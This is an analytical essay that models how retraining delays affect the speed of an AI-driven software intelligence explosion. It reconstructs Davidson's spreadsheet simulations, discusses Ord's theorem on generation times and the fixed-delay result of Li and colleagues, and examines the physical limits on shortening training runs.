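Treating research and retraining as serial overstates how much retraining slows the explosion. At the other extreme, the two steps might overlap completely, so that only the slower one limits the pace. In the example with 12 months of research and a 3-month run, the developer would not need to shorten its runs until research also took 3 months. By then, the pace would have risen fourfold, and only a quarter of the total time to infinity would remain. If the N + 1 rule applied only to that last quarter, it would lengthen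 the whole explosion by about 5% instead of 19%.

However, it is too optimistic to assume that research and training overlap completely. While a new model trains, the previous one does the research, so improvements found during the run do not yet make the researchers better. A realistic estimate would allow research to continue during training but delay the benefit until the new model is ready.

The serial picture also assumes a fixed order of events, but a developer could put several doublings into capability before shortening its runs, or do the reverse. The count of N + 1 covers a complete doubling of the pace, and during that doubling the trip can be longer or shorter than a smooth curve implies. In the example, the trip fell from 15 months to 9 before the developer shortened the run. This matters little for a forecast over many doublings, but it can matter for one that covers only the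 first few months.

### Keeping the chips busy

Halving the computation halves the length of a training run only if the same chips remain just as productive. Davidson states this condition and warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training doesn't parallelise well enough. Suppose each halving of the computation left the chips 20% less productive. A twofold efficiency gain would then shorten the run by 37.5% instead of 50%, and halving the run would take about 1.5 doublings of efficiency. With N = 5, the simple rule would give 6.5 instead of 6, and the delay would rise from 19% to 28%.

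That calculation assumes a constant loss with each halving. The effect would be different if training runs had a minimum length that no efficiency gain could reduce. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, even if AI systems shorten them a great deal. If each generation still improved capability by the same factor after run length reached its minimum, growth would settle at a fast but constant exponential rate.

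The N + 1 rule soon runs into limits of this kind. A training run that initially takes 100 days must shorten to 10 days when the pace has risen tenfold and to one day when it has risen a hundredfold. A minimum of 10 days would not delay a tenfold acceleration, but the rule would not hold much beyond that point. The rule is therefore more credible as an estimate of the time to a tenfold acceleration than of the time to an infinite pace.

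### Starting with shorter runs

The rule also assumes that training runs have been getting shorter ever since progress began to speed up. This is reasonable if automation is gradual, because developers can shorten their runs a little at a time. It is also consistent with the formula for the best run length, which halves when the doubling time halves. If developers have not been shortening their runs, the rule underestimates the delay.

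The required adjustment could be large. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes a median eightfold speed-up in software progress once AI systems can replace human researchers, with a range from twofold to 32-fold. To keep up with an eightfold speed-up, a training run that used to take 100 days would have to take about 12. Publicly reported runs still take around three months, so they show no sign of this shortening so far. If Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast, as METR estimates, its runs should be about half as long, but Anthropic has not published their length.

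If full automation arrived while training runs still took 100 days, the developer would have to shorten them. If training efficiency had doubled every 4.5 months before an eightfold speed-up, it would double about every 17 days afterwards, and a model would be nearly six doublings out of date by the end of its training run. Cutting the run to 12 days would take three doublings of efficiency, which would not make the models more capable.

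## Simulating retraining after sudden automation

Davidson's Forethought note describes how he simulated this sudden case with two simple spreadsheets, one with retraining and one without. Both start at full automation and run until AI capabilities reach infinity, which he treats as the end of the explosion.

### The two spreadsheets

The simulation starts just after the first fully automated AI researcher finishes a 100-day training run that used 10^29 computing operations, nearly 300 times as many as Grok 3. The developer then uses the same chips to improve it. In the version with retraining, the developer uses half the chips to search for better algorithms and the other half to train the AI continually. As algorithms improve, each training operation adds more effective training compute, and the automated researchers' productivity rises in proportion to their total effective training compute.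 In the version without retraining, a better algorithm makes the researchers more productive as soon as they find it.

Davidson sets the initial pace at about one doubling of algorithmic efficiency a month, roughly ten times today's pace by his estimate. In his main example, software would take 35 days to double if AI labour stayed at its first-day level. Software then reaches infinity in about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it.

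He repeated the calculation for other values of N, and then for a first training run of 30 days instead of 100. He gives no 30-day result for N = 2.

| | N = 4.3 | N = 3 | N = 2 | N = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First software doubling with labour held fixed (months) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Months to infinity without retraining | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Months to infinity with retraining, 100-day first run | 27 | 16 | 10 | 4.6 |
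| Slowdown | 3.4× | 3.2× | 3× | 3.5× |
| Months to infinity with retraining, 30-day first run | 16 | 10 | – | 3.2 |
| Slowdown | 2× | 2× | – | 2.5× |

The slowdown hardly depends on N but depends a good deal on the length of the first run. Davidson's view that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months is based on the 100-day results, where it does so only with N = 1.5.

### Rebuilding the model

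The note gives enough numbers to rebuild the version with retraining as two equations. Let R be cumulative research and e effective training compute, both equal to 1 on day 0. With time in days,

R' = e/60

e' = R^r/200

The first equation describes research. Davidson says that cumulative research would double in about 30 days if all the chips worked on it, so it takes 60 days with half of them. The second equation describes training, where the other half of the chips repeat 1/200 of the original 100-day run each day, and R^r is the efficiency of the current algorithms. The rule that technology improves as cumulative research to the power r comes from the standard growth model, and Davidson derived it in the appendices to his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*.

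For N = 3, r is 1.5, and the equations put effective training compute at 1.6 times its starting level on day 60, 2.6 times on day 100 and 13 times on day 200. These figures closely match Davidson's table, which has 1.6, 2.5 and 13. But in the text he describes the AI as more than 3 times as productive after 100 days and 100 times as productive after 200. In the equations, the hundredfold gain comes around day 285. An r slightly above 1.9 would produce it by day 200, so the text may describe an earlier version of the spreadsheet.

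Removing retraining leaves a single equation, R' = R^r/60, in which R reaches infinity after 60/(r − 1) days. For r = 1.5 that is 120 days, or 3.9 months, compared with 454 days, or 14.9 months, with retraining. Davidson's figures of 5 and 16 months are a little longer, probably because a spreadsheet calculates growth in steps. If each row is one day, growth lags slightly behind the smooth curve, and R takes some extra rows to become too large for the spreadsheet to hold. A rough calculation with daily steps gives 4.6 and 16 months.

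The reconstruction also fits the columns for N = 4.3 and N = 1.5, but not the one for N = 2. With r = 2, the equations give 0.8 months for software to double at fixed labour, compared with 1.1 in the table, and 7.7 months for the explosion with retraining, compared with 10. Davidson probably used a lower r in that column. The difference matters for his ten-month floor because he considers N = 2 possible, and in the equations an explosion with a 100-day first run takes more than ten months only if N is above about 2.3. At his central guess of N = 5, which isn't in the table, the equations give 29 months with retraining and 8 without.

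The way he divides the chips is a second mismatch. Davidson writes that all the compute goes to research in the version without retraining. But he also says that both spreadsheets start with the 35-day doubling, which assumes that research gets only half the chips. With half the chips, the doubling takes 60 × (2^(1/1.5) − 1) = 35 days, and with all of them it would take under 18. His threefold slowdown therefore measures only the delay and leaves out the research that the developer gives up by using half its chips for training. If a developer that never had to retrain could put all its chips into research, the explosion would take 60 days, and retraining would make it more than seven times as long.

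The even split is at least a sensible choice for a developer that has to retrain. If a share x of the chips is used for research, the late growth rate in these equations is proportional to the square root of x(1 − x), which is highest when x is one half.

Anyone who changes the model's starting pace should check which definition of "doubling time" they are using. Without retraining, software would double in 35 days if labour stayed fixed, in 28 days if the initial percentage growth rate stayed fixed, and in 25 days as the model actually runs. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the definition can matter in the calibration by Chan and colleagues. A doubling time of 4.5 months leads to infinity after 16.7 months if it describes the initial growth rate, and after 19 months if it is the actual length of the first doubling.

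### Whether progress still accelerates

It is easy to show that retraining does not stop the explosion in this model. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

de/dR = 0.3 × R^r / e

Multiplying both sides by e and integrating from the starting point gives

e² = 1 + (0.6/(r + 1)) × (R^(r+1) − 1)

Once R is large, e and the speed of research are both proportional to R^((r+1)/2). Growth reaches infinity at a finite date when that exponent is above 1, which happens exactly when r is above 1, the same threshold as without retraining. At r = 1 both versions settle into steady exponential growth, but cumulative research doubles every 76 days with retraining and every 42 days without it.

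Other models that add friction to the loop give the same result. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) analyses small disturbances in a model where research gains feed back after a delay. A small speed-up dies away if the feedback is below a critical strength and reinforces itself if the feedback is above it. The delay affects how soon the acceleration becomes visible but doesn't change the critical strength. Because the analysis covers only small disturbances, feedback above the critical strength doesn't by itself imply that capability grows without limit.

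Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with improvements that arrive at random times, each multiplying software quality by some factor. In their model, singular growth is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, however large the improvements are. Larger improvements delay the singularity if the average initial pace stays the same. With the inputs from Chan and colleagues, Li and colleagues' formulas give an average time to the singularity of about 17 months when improvements are tiny, 19 months when each doubles software quality, and 25 months when each multiplies it by ten.

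All of this assumes that the delay can shrink as progress speeds up. A delay of fixed length rules out singular growth, whatever r is.

### Why the slowdown is threefold and not 20%

In Davidson's theoretical analysis, retraining lengthens the explosion by only about 20%. He attributes the larger slowdown in the spreadsheets to their first training run, which still takes 100 days, whereas the theory assumes that developers have already shortened their runs as progress sped up.

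The 30-day results support this explanation, since the slowdown falls from about threefold to about twofold. The equations make it possible to go further. For r = 1.5, where N is 3:

| Length of first run (days) | Months to infinity with retraining | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.9 | 3.8× |
| 30 | 8.7 | 2.2× |
| 24 | 7.9 | 2.0× |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.3× |

The 10-day case is weak evidence for the theory. Its slowdown matches the predicted 1.33 when N rises from 3 to 4, but the two spreadsheets aren't directly comparable when runs are short.

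In the version with retraining, the AI keeps adding to the training from its first run. If that run took 10 days, half the chips can double the total training in another 20 days without better algorithms, a gain that the version without retraining leaves out. With a 5-day first run, the simulation finishes slightly sooner with retraining than without it, so the difference between the two versions isn't a sensible measure of delay.

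The 24-day case is more informative because training and research start in balance, so e equals R^1.25 from the first day and there is no slow start. The explosion still takes exactly twice as long as it would without retraining, because it accelerates more slowly. The pace doubles after six software doublings instead of three, since the growth rate with retraining is proportional to R^0.25 and software quality is R^1.5.

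Six is 2N rather than N + 1. The corrected count, N × (1 + λ), also gives six, because research in the spreadsheets accumulates in direct proportion to AI labour, which means λ = 1.

Davidson's explanation accounts for only part of the gap. With a 100-day first run, the slow start contributes a factor of about 1.9 to the slowdown, and the weaker acceleration contributes a factor of 2. Shortening runs in advance removes only the first factor. A forecaster who expects gradual automation but accepts λ = 1 should therefore expect a slowdown closer to twofold than to 20%. If λ were 0.3, the second factor would be only about 1.3.

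### Training each generation from scratch

The spreadsheets effectively simulate a developer that keeps training the same network with better and better methods, rather than one that trains from scratch. The original 10^29 operations stay in the total permanently, and each day's training adds to them. A new network design would require new weights, so the developer would have to repeat all the old training before the new model matched its predecessor.

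Davidson's note links to a version by the researcher Ege Erdil in which developers must retrain new models from scratch, but reports no results from it. The retraining variant in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses the N + 1 rule instead of simulating the runs one by one.

A worked example can show how much the difference might matter, though its inputs are chosen for illustration and its result is not a forecast. It keeps r = 1.5, the same chips and the same even split, but assumes that each generation needs three times the effective training compute of the last. The recipe is fixed when a run starts, the developer trains one model at a time, and the researchers become more productive only when the new model is finished.

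On day 0 the researchers have productivity 1, so R = 1 + s/60 after s days. A run that starts on day s takes 600/R^1.5 days. A run started on day 0 would take 600 days, because the developer would be using old algorithms to train a much larger model. The finishing day, s + 600/R^1.5, is earliest when R^2.5 = 15, or R = 2.95. The developer therefore waits 117 days, trains for 118, and finishes on day 235. Sevilla and colleagues analysed the same choice between waiting and starting, and the best run length is again 1/g, with g measured at the start of the run.

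The new model makes research three times as fast, and the calculation repeats. For the second generation, the wait is 44 days and training takes 95. The next three runs take 76, 61 and 49 days. The table compares the result with the two earlier models.

| Researchers' productivity | Day reached without retraining | Day reached by adding to the old model | Day reached from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
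| 3× | 37 | 111 | 235 |
| 9× | 62 | 180 | 374 |
| 27× | 80 | 234 | 485 |
| 81× | 92 | 277 | 575 |
| 243× | 101 | 312 | 646 |
| Infinity | 120 | 454 | 938 |

Training from scratch takes about twice as long as adding to the old model, and nearly eight times as long as no retraining. Progress still accelerates, because the second generation takes 59% as long as the first, and each one after that takes about 80% as long as the one before. The generation times therefore have a finite sum, which satisfies Ord's condition for singular growth, that generation times shrink rapidly towards zero. If each generation multiplies effective training compute by f, the ratio between successive generation times settles at f^(−(r−1)/(r+1)). This ratio is below 1 whenever r is above 1, so the threshold stays at r = 1 even when each generation is trained from scratch.

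The size of the step matters less than one might expect:

| Effective compute relative to last generation | First generation (days) | Each generation from the third on, relative to the one before | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 164 | about 92% | 31 |
| 2× | 191 | 87% | 30 |
| 3× | 235 | 80% | 31 |
| 10× | 418 | 63% | 36 |

Very large steps are slow because the AI researchers work for more than a year before they get any better. Small steps are inefficient because, when a generation needs only 1.5 times the effective compute of the last, two-thirds of each run goes into matching the old model. A developer that could add to existing weights would avoid this repeated training, and could improve its AI in steps as small as it liked.

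The other inputs matter more. In the example, the training chips stand idle while the developer waits for better algorithms. If they did research during that time, productivity would reach infinity in 23 months instead of 31 with threefold steps. If the chips still stood idle between runs but the first fully automated system had taken 30 days to train instead of 100, it would take 18 months. But the example leaves out reinforcement learning and testing, and assumes that every new model starts work the day its training ends. If such work took a month per generation while half the chips continued doing research, it would add only about 3.6 months by the time productivity had risen 243-fold, because the extra research would shorten each later wait by 10 days. If that month never got shorter, productivity could no longer reach infinity in a finite time.

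## Choosing how the delay changes over time

Whether a model can reach infinity depends on how its delay changes as progress speeds up, and hardly at all on how long the delay is at the start. A modeller can keep the delay fixed, let it shrink without limit, or let it shrink to a minimum.

Suppose each generation of AI systems makes software four times as good, and the first takes six months. The table shows how much software has improved if every generation takes six months, and if each takes 20% less time than the last, with and without a one-month minimum.

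| Month | Always six months | 20% shorter each time, no minimum | 20% shorter each time, minimum of one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16× | 16× | 16× |
| 24 | 256× | 16,384× | 16,384× |
| 30 | 1,024× | infinite | 67 million× |
| 36 | 4,096× | – | 275 billion× |

If generation times have no minimum, they add up to 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months, so software quality in the model becomes infinite at month 30. A minimum prevents this, but the two versions are identical for the first 26 months, by which time software is more than 260,000 times as good as at the start.

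### Ord's theorem

The growth equation compounds every improvement continuously. Ord starts instead from a difference equation, in which capability changes once per trip round the loop:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Here A_n is capability after n trips, and f gives the gain from the next one. This equation cannot reach infinity in a finite number of trips, because each trip adds a finite gain. If f(A) is A², for example, the continuous version reaches infinity at a finite date, but in the difference equation the number of digits in A only roughly doubles with each trip.

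A difference equation counts trips but doesn't include dates. Ord therefore gives each trip its own generation time T_n, so that trip n ends at T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n. His theorem states that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The infinite sum of the generation times is finite.
- Capability eventually exceeds every finite level.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at that date. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many trips cannot take it past that bound. If the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no upper bound, infinitely many trips finish by a finite date, and by then capability has passed every finite level.

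Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other, as Ord shows with two extreme loops. In the first, each trip multiplies capability by 2^A, which is extraordinarily fast growth, but generation times fall only as 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so there is no singularity. In the second, generation times fall as 1/n^1.01, and trip n adds only 1/n to capability. Growth is singular because the generation times now have a finite sum and the gains do not.

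Knowing that one of these loops is singular tells us little about how fast its capability grows. If the first trip takes one month and capability starts at 1, the loop without a singularity completes four trips in just over two months, and its capability is then a number with 620 digits. In the same time, capability in the singular loop rises by about 2. It reaches infinity after about 101 months, but halfway through that time it has risen by only about 69.

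### Earlier versions of the idea

Models of this kind are older than the current debate. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI theorist Solomonoff (1985) imagined a constant budget that buys artificial computer scientists. As computing gets cheaper, the budget adds them faster, and the more of them there are, the faster computing gets cheaper. He assumed that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years.

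If each year's budget could buy a tenth of that community's capacity at the starting price, Solomonoff's equations reach infinity after about 11 years. This takes 4.6 years with ten times the budget and 21.5 years with a tenth of it. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he still thought at least hundredfold growth within the 11 years was very likely. His model can reach infinity because the time in which computing costs halve can shrink without limit.

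In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modeled knowledge as growing at a rate that depends on computing power. Growth is exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, and singular if computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge. Moravec looked for the boundary between singular and slower growth, but could tell only that it lay somewhere between these two cases.

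Four years later he came much closer to it. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that

dx/dt = x × (1 + log x)

gives x = exp(exp(t) − 1), an exponential of an exponential, which is enormous but finite at every date. Squaring the factor in brackets gives x = exp(t/(1 − t)), which reaches infinity at t = 1.

In continuous equations, growth is superexponential but not singular only in this narrow zone. Ord finds that this kind of growth becomes the normal case once each trip around the loop takes time. Any loop whose gains rise quickly enough produces it, unless generation times also fall rapidly towards zero.

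### A fixed delay in the growth equation

Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the growth equation itself. They assume that a new idea improves the research workforce only after a deployment delay D:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t−D))^λ

The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the software that exists now, but the automated researchers run on software that is D months old. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay removes the singularity, however short the delay and however high r is.

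The proof first simplifies the equation. If B stands for A^β, it becomes

dB/dt = C × B(t−D)^r, with C = βck^λ

During the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on software from before the start, which is known and finite. Integrating it gives a finite B throughout those months. Those values of B then determine the right-hand side for the next D months, and so on. Every date is reached in a finite number of steps, so B is finite at every date.

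The same steps show how fast B grows. Once B is large, it rises over each delay to roughly its own r-th power, so its logarithm is multiplied by about r. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A therefore doubles, in the long run, every

D × ln(2)/ln(r)

With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, from the calibration by Chan and colleagues, the logarithm of the total improvement doubles every 6.4 months. Each doubling squares the total improvement, so a tenfold improvement would become a hundredfold, then 10,000-fold, then 100 million-fold.

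In this formula, r is λ/β. It is easy to confuse with Ord's r, which is 1 + λ − β, because both are about 1.39 in this calibration. But with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, λ/β is 3 and Ord's r is 1.2. For a three-month delay, the logarithm then doubles every 1.9 months, but using Ord's r by mistake would give a doubling time of 11.4 months.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* contains a matching limit. However fast research becomes, a small speed-up cannot grow at a rate above ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay and R compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. This is weaker support than it may seem, because if capability is measured on a logarithmic scale and both the feedback strength and the rate at which research gets harder are constant, the model's equation is the same as Li and colleagues', and R equals r.

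The theorem also assumes that all feedback passes through the delay. Li and colleagues say it does not cover systems that also have an instantaneous feedback channel, such as improvements that developers can apply to a model already in use.

### What a fixed delay costs

Knowing that there is no singularity doesn't help much in estimating how long a given improvement takes. The next table uses the same calibration, with an initial growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The columns with a delay come from integrating the equation numerically, separately for each delay.

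| Improvement in software | No delay (months) | 3-month delay, software flat before the start | 3-month delay, software already improving | 6.5-month delay, software already improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 9.9 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 12 |
| 100× | 13.9 | 26.3 | 18.6 | 21 |
| 1,000× | 15.5 | 32.8 | 23.5 | 27 |
| Infinity | 16.7 | never | never | never |

Li and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the case where software was not improving before the start. A thousandfold improvement then takes about 33 months, a little over twice as long as without a delay.

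Much of that difference comes from assuming that software did not improve during the three months before the start. The research workforce then cannot improve during the first three months after it, while new ideas become harder to find, so progress slows at first. Software is only 1.46 times its starting level after three months, and it takes longer to improve tenfold than the 14.9 months it would take at a constant pace of one doubling every 4.5 months.

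A more realistic assumption is that software is already doubling every 4.5 months at the start, with the delay included in that pace. New models trained on earlier ideas then keep arriving from the first day. The thousandfold improvement takes 23.5 months, so the delay adds 8 months instead of 17.

The delay in this equation runs from when researchers find an improvement to when it makes the automated workforce better. In the earlier estimate of a whole generation, that part took about 6.5 months. Using 6.5 months instead of three adds only about four months to the time a thousandfold improvement takes, if the initial pace is the same. Anyone using the equation therefore needs to establish what the measured pace already includes before refining the delay.

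None of these cases is slow. At a constant pace, a thousandfold improvement would take 45 months. With a fixed three-month delay and software already improving, the same improvement takes about half as long, and by the end software doubles every 1.3 months. Without a delay, it would double every nine days at that point, so the delay greatly slows the later stages.

The long-run formula is inaccurate for this early period. With a flat start, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold improvement, which doubles the logarithm, takes nearly 11 months, while the formula gives 6.4.

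*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes a more extreme numerical scenario. With a fixed six-month delay and very strong feedback, AI moves from the paper's threshold for human-level AI to its threshold for superintelligence in 0.45 years, which is shorter than the delay. Without feedback, this takes 72 years. The inputs are illustrative, and there is no direct evidence for the strength of the feedback, but the scenario shows that a fixed delay alone does not guarantee a gradual transition.

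With a fixed delay, growth can keep accelerating only if each generation brings a larger improvement than the last. In the case where software is already improving, it becomes about 1.6 times as good in the first three months, 4.4 times as good in the three months before it reaches a thousandfold improvement, and about 18 times as good in the three months before it reaches a millionfold improvement. A critic can reasonably doubt that one generation of AI systems could design a successor so much better than itself. If the improvement per generation has an upper limit, growth with a fixed delay is at most exponential, as the retraining objection assumes.

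### When generations stop getting shorter

Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero because the shortest loops that might contribute to an explosion improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. The loops range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips. He expects the shortest ones to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes. How short a generation could become depends largely on how much a training run can be shortened.

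He describes an explosion with such a minimum as a series of phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI systems take over more of the work, generation time falls towards machine speed and growth becomes superexponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. Eventually capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

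In the opening example, the fast exponential begins after 26 months. Software then improves fourfold every month, or about 17 million-fold a year, until some other limit slows it. The percentage growth rate has stopped rising, but few people would say the explosion has ended.

The exponential phase also depends on each generation improving capability by the same factor, which Ord considers quite plausible but does not derive. If each generation added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear once generation time reached its minimum. If the factor itself kept growing, as in Li and colleagues' equation, growth would remain superexponential even with a fixed delay. A forecast that includes a minimum generation time therefore also needs an estimate of how much each generation can improve on the last.

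Ord lists the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and training data as possible ceilings, any of which might stop progress far below the limits of intelligence itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models a ceiling as a point that becomes harder to approach the closer progress gets. Near it, the growing difficulty outweighs the feedback, and small speed-ups die away. A major scientific advance could move the ceiling and start another period of acceleration.

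### Why other retraining models reach infinity

The singularity still occurs under Davidson's N + 1 rule, in his spreadsheet simulations, and in the worked example where developers train every generation from scratch. This is consistent with Ord's theorem, because the delay shrinks toward zero in all three. The spreadsheets have no separate generations, and better algorithms immediately make each day's training more productive.

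The theorem by Li and colleagues that a fixed delay removes the singularity does not refute Davidson's view that AI could improve enormously within a year or two. Davidson could reply that he never forecast infinite capabilities, since he writes in his Forethought note that capabilities would in reality reach some other limit first.

Ord adds that some measures can harmlessly go to infinity. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, could also go to infinity while a system still lacked abilities that the tasks do not test.

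The date at which software reaches infinity is still a convenient summary of a model without a delay. In the calibration above, a thousandfold improvement arrives 93% of the way to that date, so it hardly matters which of the two is used. A model with a fixed delay has no such date, so a fair comparison between models needs a finite target, such as a thousandfold improvement in software or a tenfold rise in the pace of improvement.

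The choice of rule can depend on how far ahead the forecast goes. A shrinking delay is reasonable until generation time reaches its minimum, and a fixed delay after that. Public data on the length of training runs so far give little support for a shrinking delay, but they come from before full automation, when developers had less reason to hurry.

Data on capabilities alone cannot show which rule applies. Ord points out that if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and the pattern continued, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, even though the growth might look like the approach to a singularity. Doubling times can also fall while the generation time stays fixed, if each generation brings a larger improvement than the last. He therefore suggests requiring frontier AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement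 learning.

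## Testing how far training runs can be shortened

The retraining delay can realistically shrink only if developers can keep turning efficiency gains into shorter training runs. But some of the work in a run must happen in sequence, which sets a minimum run length that extra chips cannot reduce.

### Steps and the time they take

In each of the many small steps of a training run, the chips process a batch of training text and work out how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. The next step has to wait, because it starts from the new weights. If tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the text, then

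run length = (training tokens / tokens per batch) × time per step

The work within each step is also sequential, because a network is a stack of layers and each layer needs the output of the one before. The chips work forward through the stack to get the model's predictions, then backward to get the corrections. More chips can share the work on a layer, but they have to exchange results, and even a tiny calculation or message takes a few microseconds.

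*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) was the first detailed analysis of these limits for very large runs. It estimates that one matrix multiplication, including its communication, takes at least about 9 microseconds. Each layer of the simplified network it considers needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step through 100 layers takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.

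Davidson's simulation starts with a training run of 10^29 operations that takes 100 days. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption of 20 training tokens per weight, that run would train a model with 29 trillion weights on 577 trillion tokens. At 4 million tokens per batch, the run would take 144 million steps. Over 100 days, that is 60 milliseconds per step, about 17 times the minimum. The run therefore could not take less than six days, however many chips the developer had.

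Better algorithms also lower this minimum, because a smaller run has fewer steps. The table assumes that efficiency gains shrink the model and its training data by equal factors.

| Efficiency gain | Run length on the same chips, if they stay fully productive | Minimum run length with any number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 6 days |
| 10× | 10 days | 1.9 days |
| 100× | 1 day | 14 hours |
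| 1,000× | 2.4 hours | 4.6 hours |

The two columns are equal at a gain of about 280, when the run takes nine hours. Chips start to lose time to these microsecond delays when a run is about three times its minimum length, which in this example happens at a gain of about 30, with a three-day run. By this measure, a tenfold acceleration, which requires ten-day runs, therefore looks feasible, while a hundredfold one would waste some of the chips' time.

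A developer that wants its automated researchers to need less computation to run would train a smaller model on more text, which raises the minimum run length. A model with a fifth as many weights, trained on five times as many tokens, takes the same computation to train, but the minimum run length rises from 6 days to 30.

### Keeping every chip supplied with data

Moving data usually becomes a problem before these tiny delays do. An H100, the Nvidia chip that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used as their main example, can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to load one byte from memory, so it stays busy only if it uses each number many times. When a developer splits a model across more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece, reuses its numbers less, and spends more time waiting for data.

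Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run across a cluster. For three-month runs on H100s, they found that chips begin to lose productivity when the run's total size exceeds about 2 × 10^28 operations. Above roughly 2 × 10^31, a three-month run is impossible even if the developer accepts very low productivity. Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10^26 operations, so neither limit was close at the time.

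Both limits on the size of a training run grow with the square of its length, so they fall quickly as runs get shorter. Adding H100s could shorten a run of Grok 3's size to 12 days before the chips became less productive. A one-day run could efficiently use only about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, less than 1% of Grok 3's total.

The same problem arises in a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips is fixed and the runs shrink. Suppose a run is already at the efficient limit and algorithms become four times as efficient. The new model has half as many weights, so only half the chips can work on it efficiently, and the run takes half as long. Halving the run's length therefore takes two doublings of efficiency instead of the one assumed in the N + 1 rule. If this applied throughout, N would rise from 5 to 7, nearly doubling the delay. The developer would offset some of the added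 delay by using the spare chips for research.

Davidson's 100-day run of 10^29 operations would be too large to train efficiently on H100s with an ordinary network. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that faster networks on sale in 2024 could raise the limit for a three-month run to around 10^30 operations.

### How large a batch can get

Larger batches mean fewer steps. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how the weights should change, and averaging over more text makes the estimate more accurate, so the developer can take a larger step. Once the estimate is accurate enough, extra text adds little. In a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier work, the progress made in one step is

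maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, each training step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch size from there raises this to two-thirds, so each step uses twice the computation to make a third more progress.

*LIBRA* (2026), which adjusts batch sizes during training, treats the critical size as a point where developers start trading tokens for time rather than as a hard limit. The price of going further rises steeply. A related formula, which Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes, is

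(steps / minimum steps − 1) × (tokens / minimum tokens − 1) = 1

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. Cutting the steps to 1.1 times the minimum raises the tokens to 11 times the minimum, so the developer does 5.5 times as much computation to save 45% of the steps. This could make sense if the developer has idle chips, but it makes the run longer if the number of chips is fixed and they are all already busy.

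Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows slowly, as the sixth root of training computation. They also considered faster growth, close to the cube root, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported. In their simulator, that change alone raised the efficient limit from 2 × 10^28 operations to 3 × 10^33. They called this rather optimistic, and complained that researchers had paid little attention to an important question.

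Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly on two open models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They took saved copies from different points in training and continued each one for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes to find the largest that did no harm. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. The usual estimate, based on the noise in each batch, was too low by several orders of magnitude. By starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps.

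Schaipp fitted a formula to a large set of training runs and found that the best batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.57, regardless of model size. With ten times as many tokens, the best batch is 3.7 times as large and the run takes 2.7 times as many steps. For the 577 trillion tokens in the example above, the best batch would be about 150 million tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses another formula to choose its batch sizes, which gives a critical batch size of about 200 million tokens here.

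With 150 million tokens per batch, the minimum run length in the example falls from six days to under four hours. But the model may also get deeper. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's relation between depth and size would give it about 380 layers instead of 100, which would raise the minimum to about 14 hours. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the runs it is based on, and the published exponents range from 0.38 to 0.69. Even so, the number of steps alone is unlikely to keep runs much longer than a day.

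### Better optimizers

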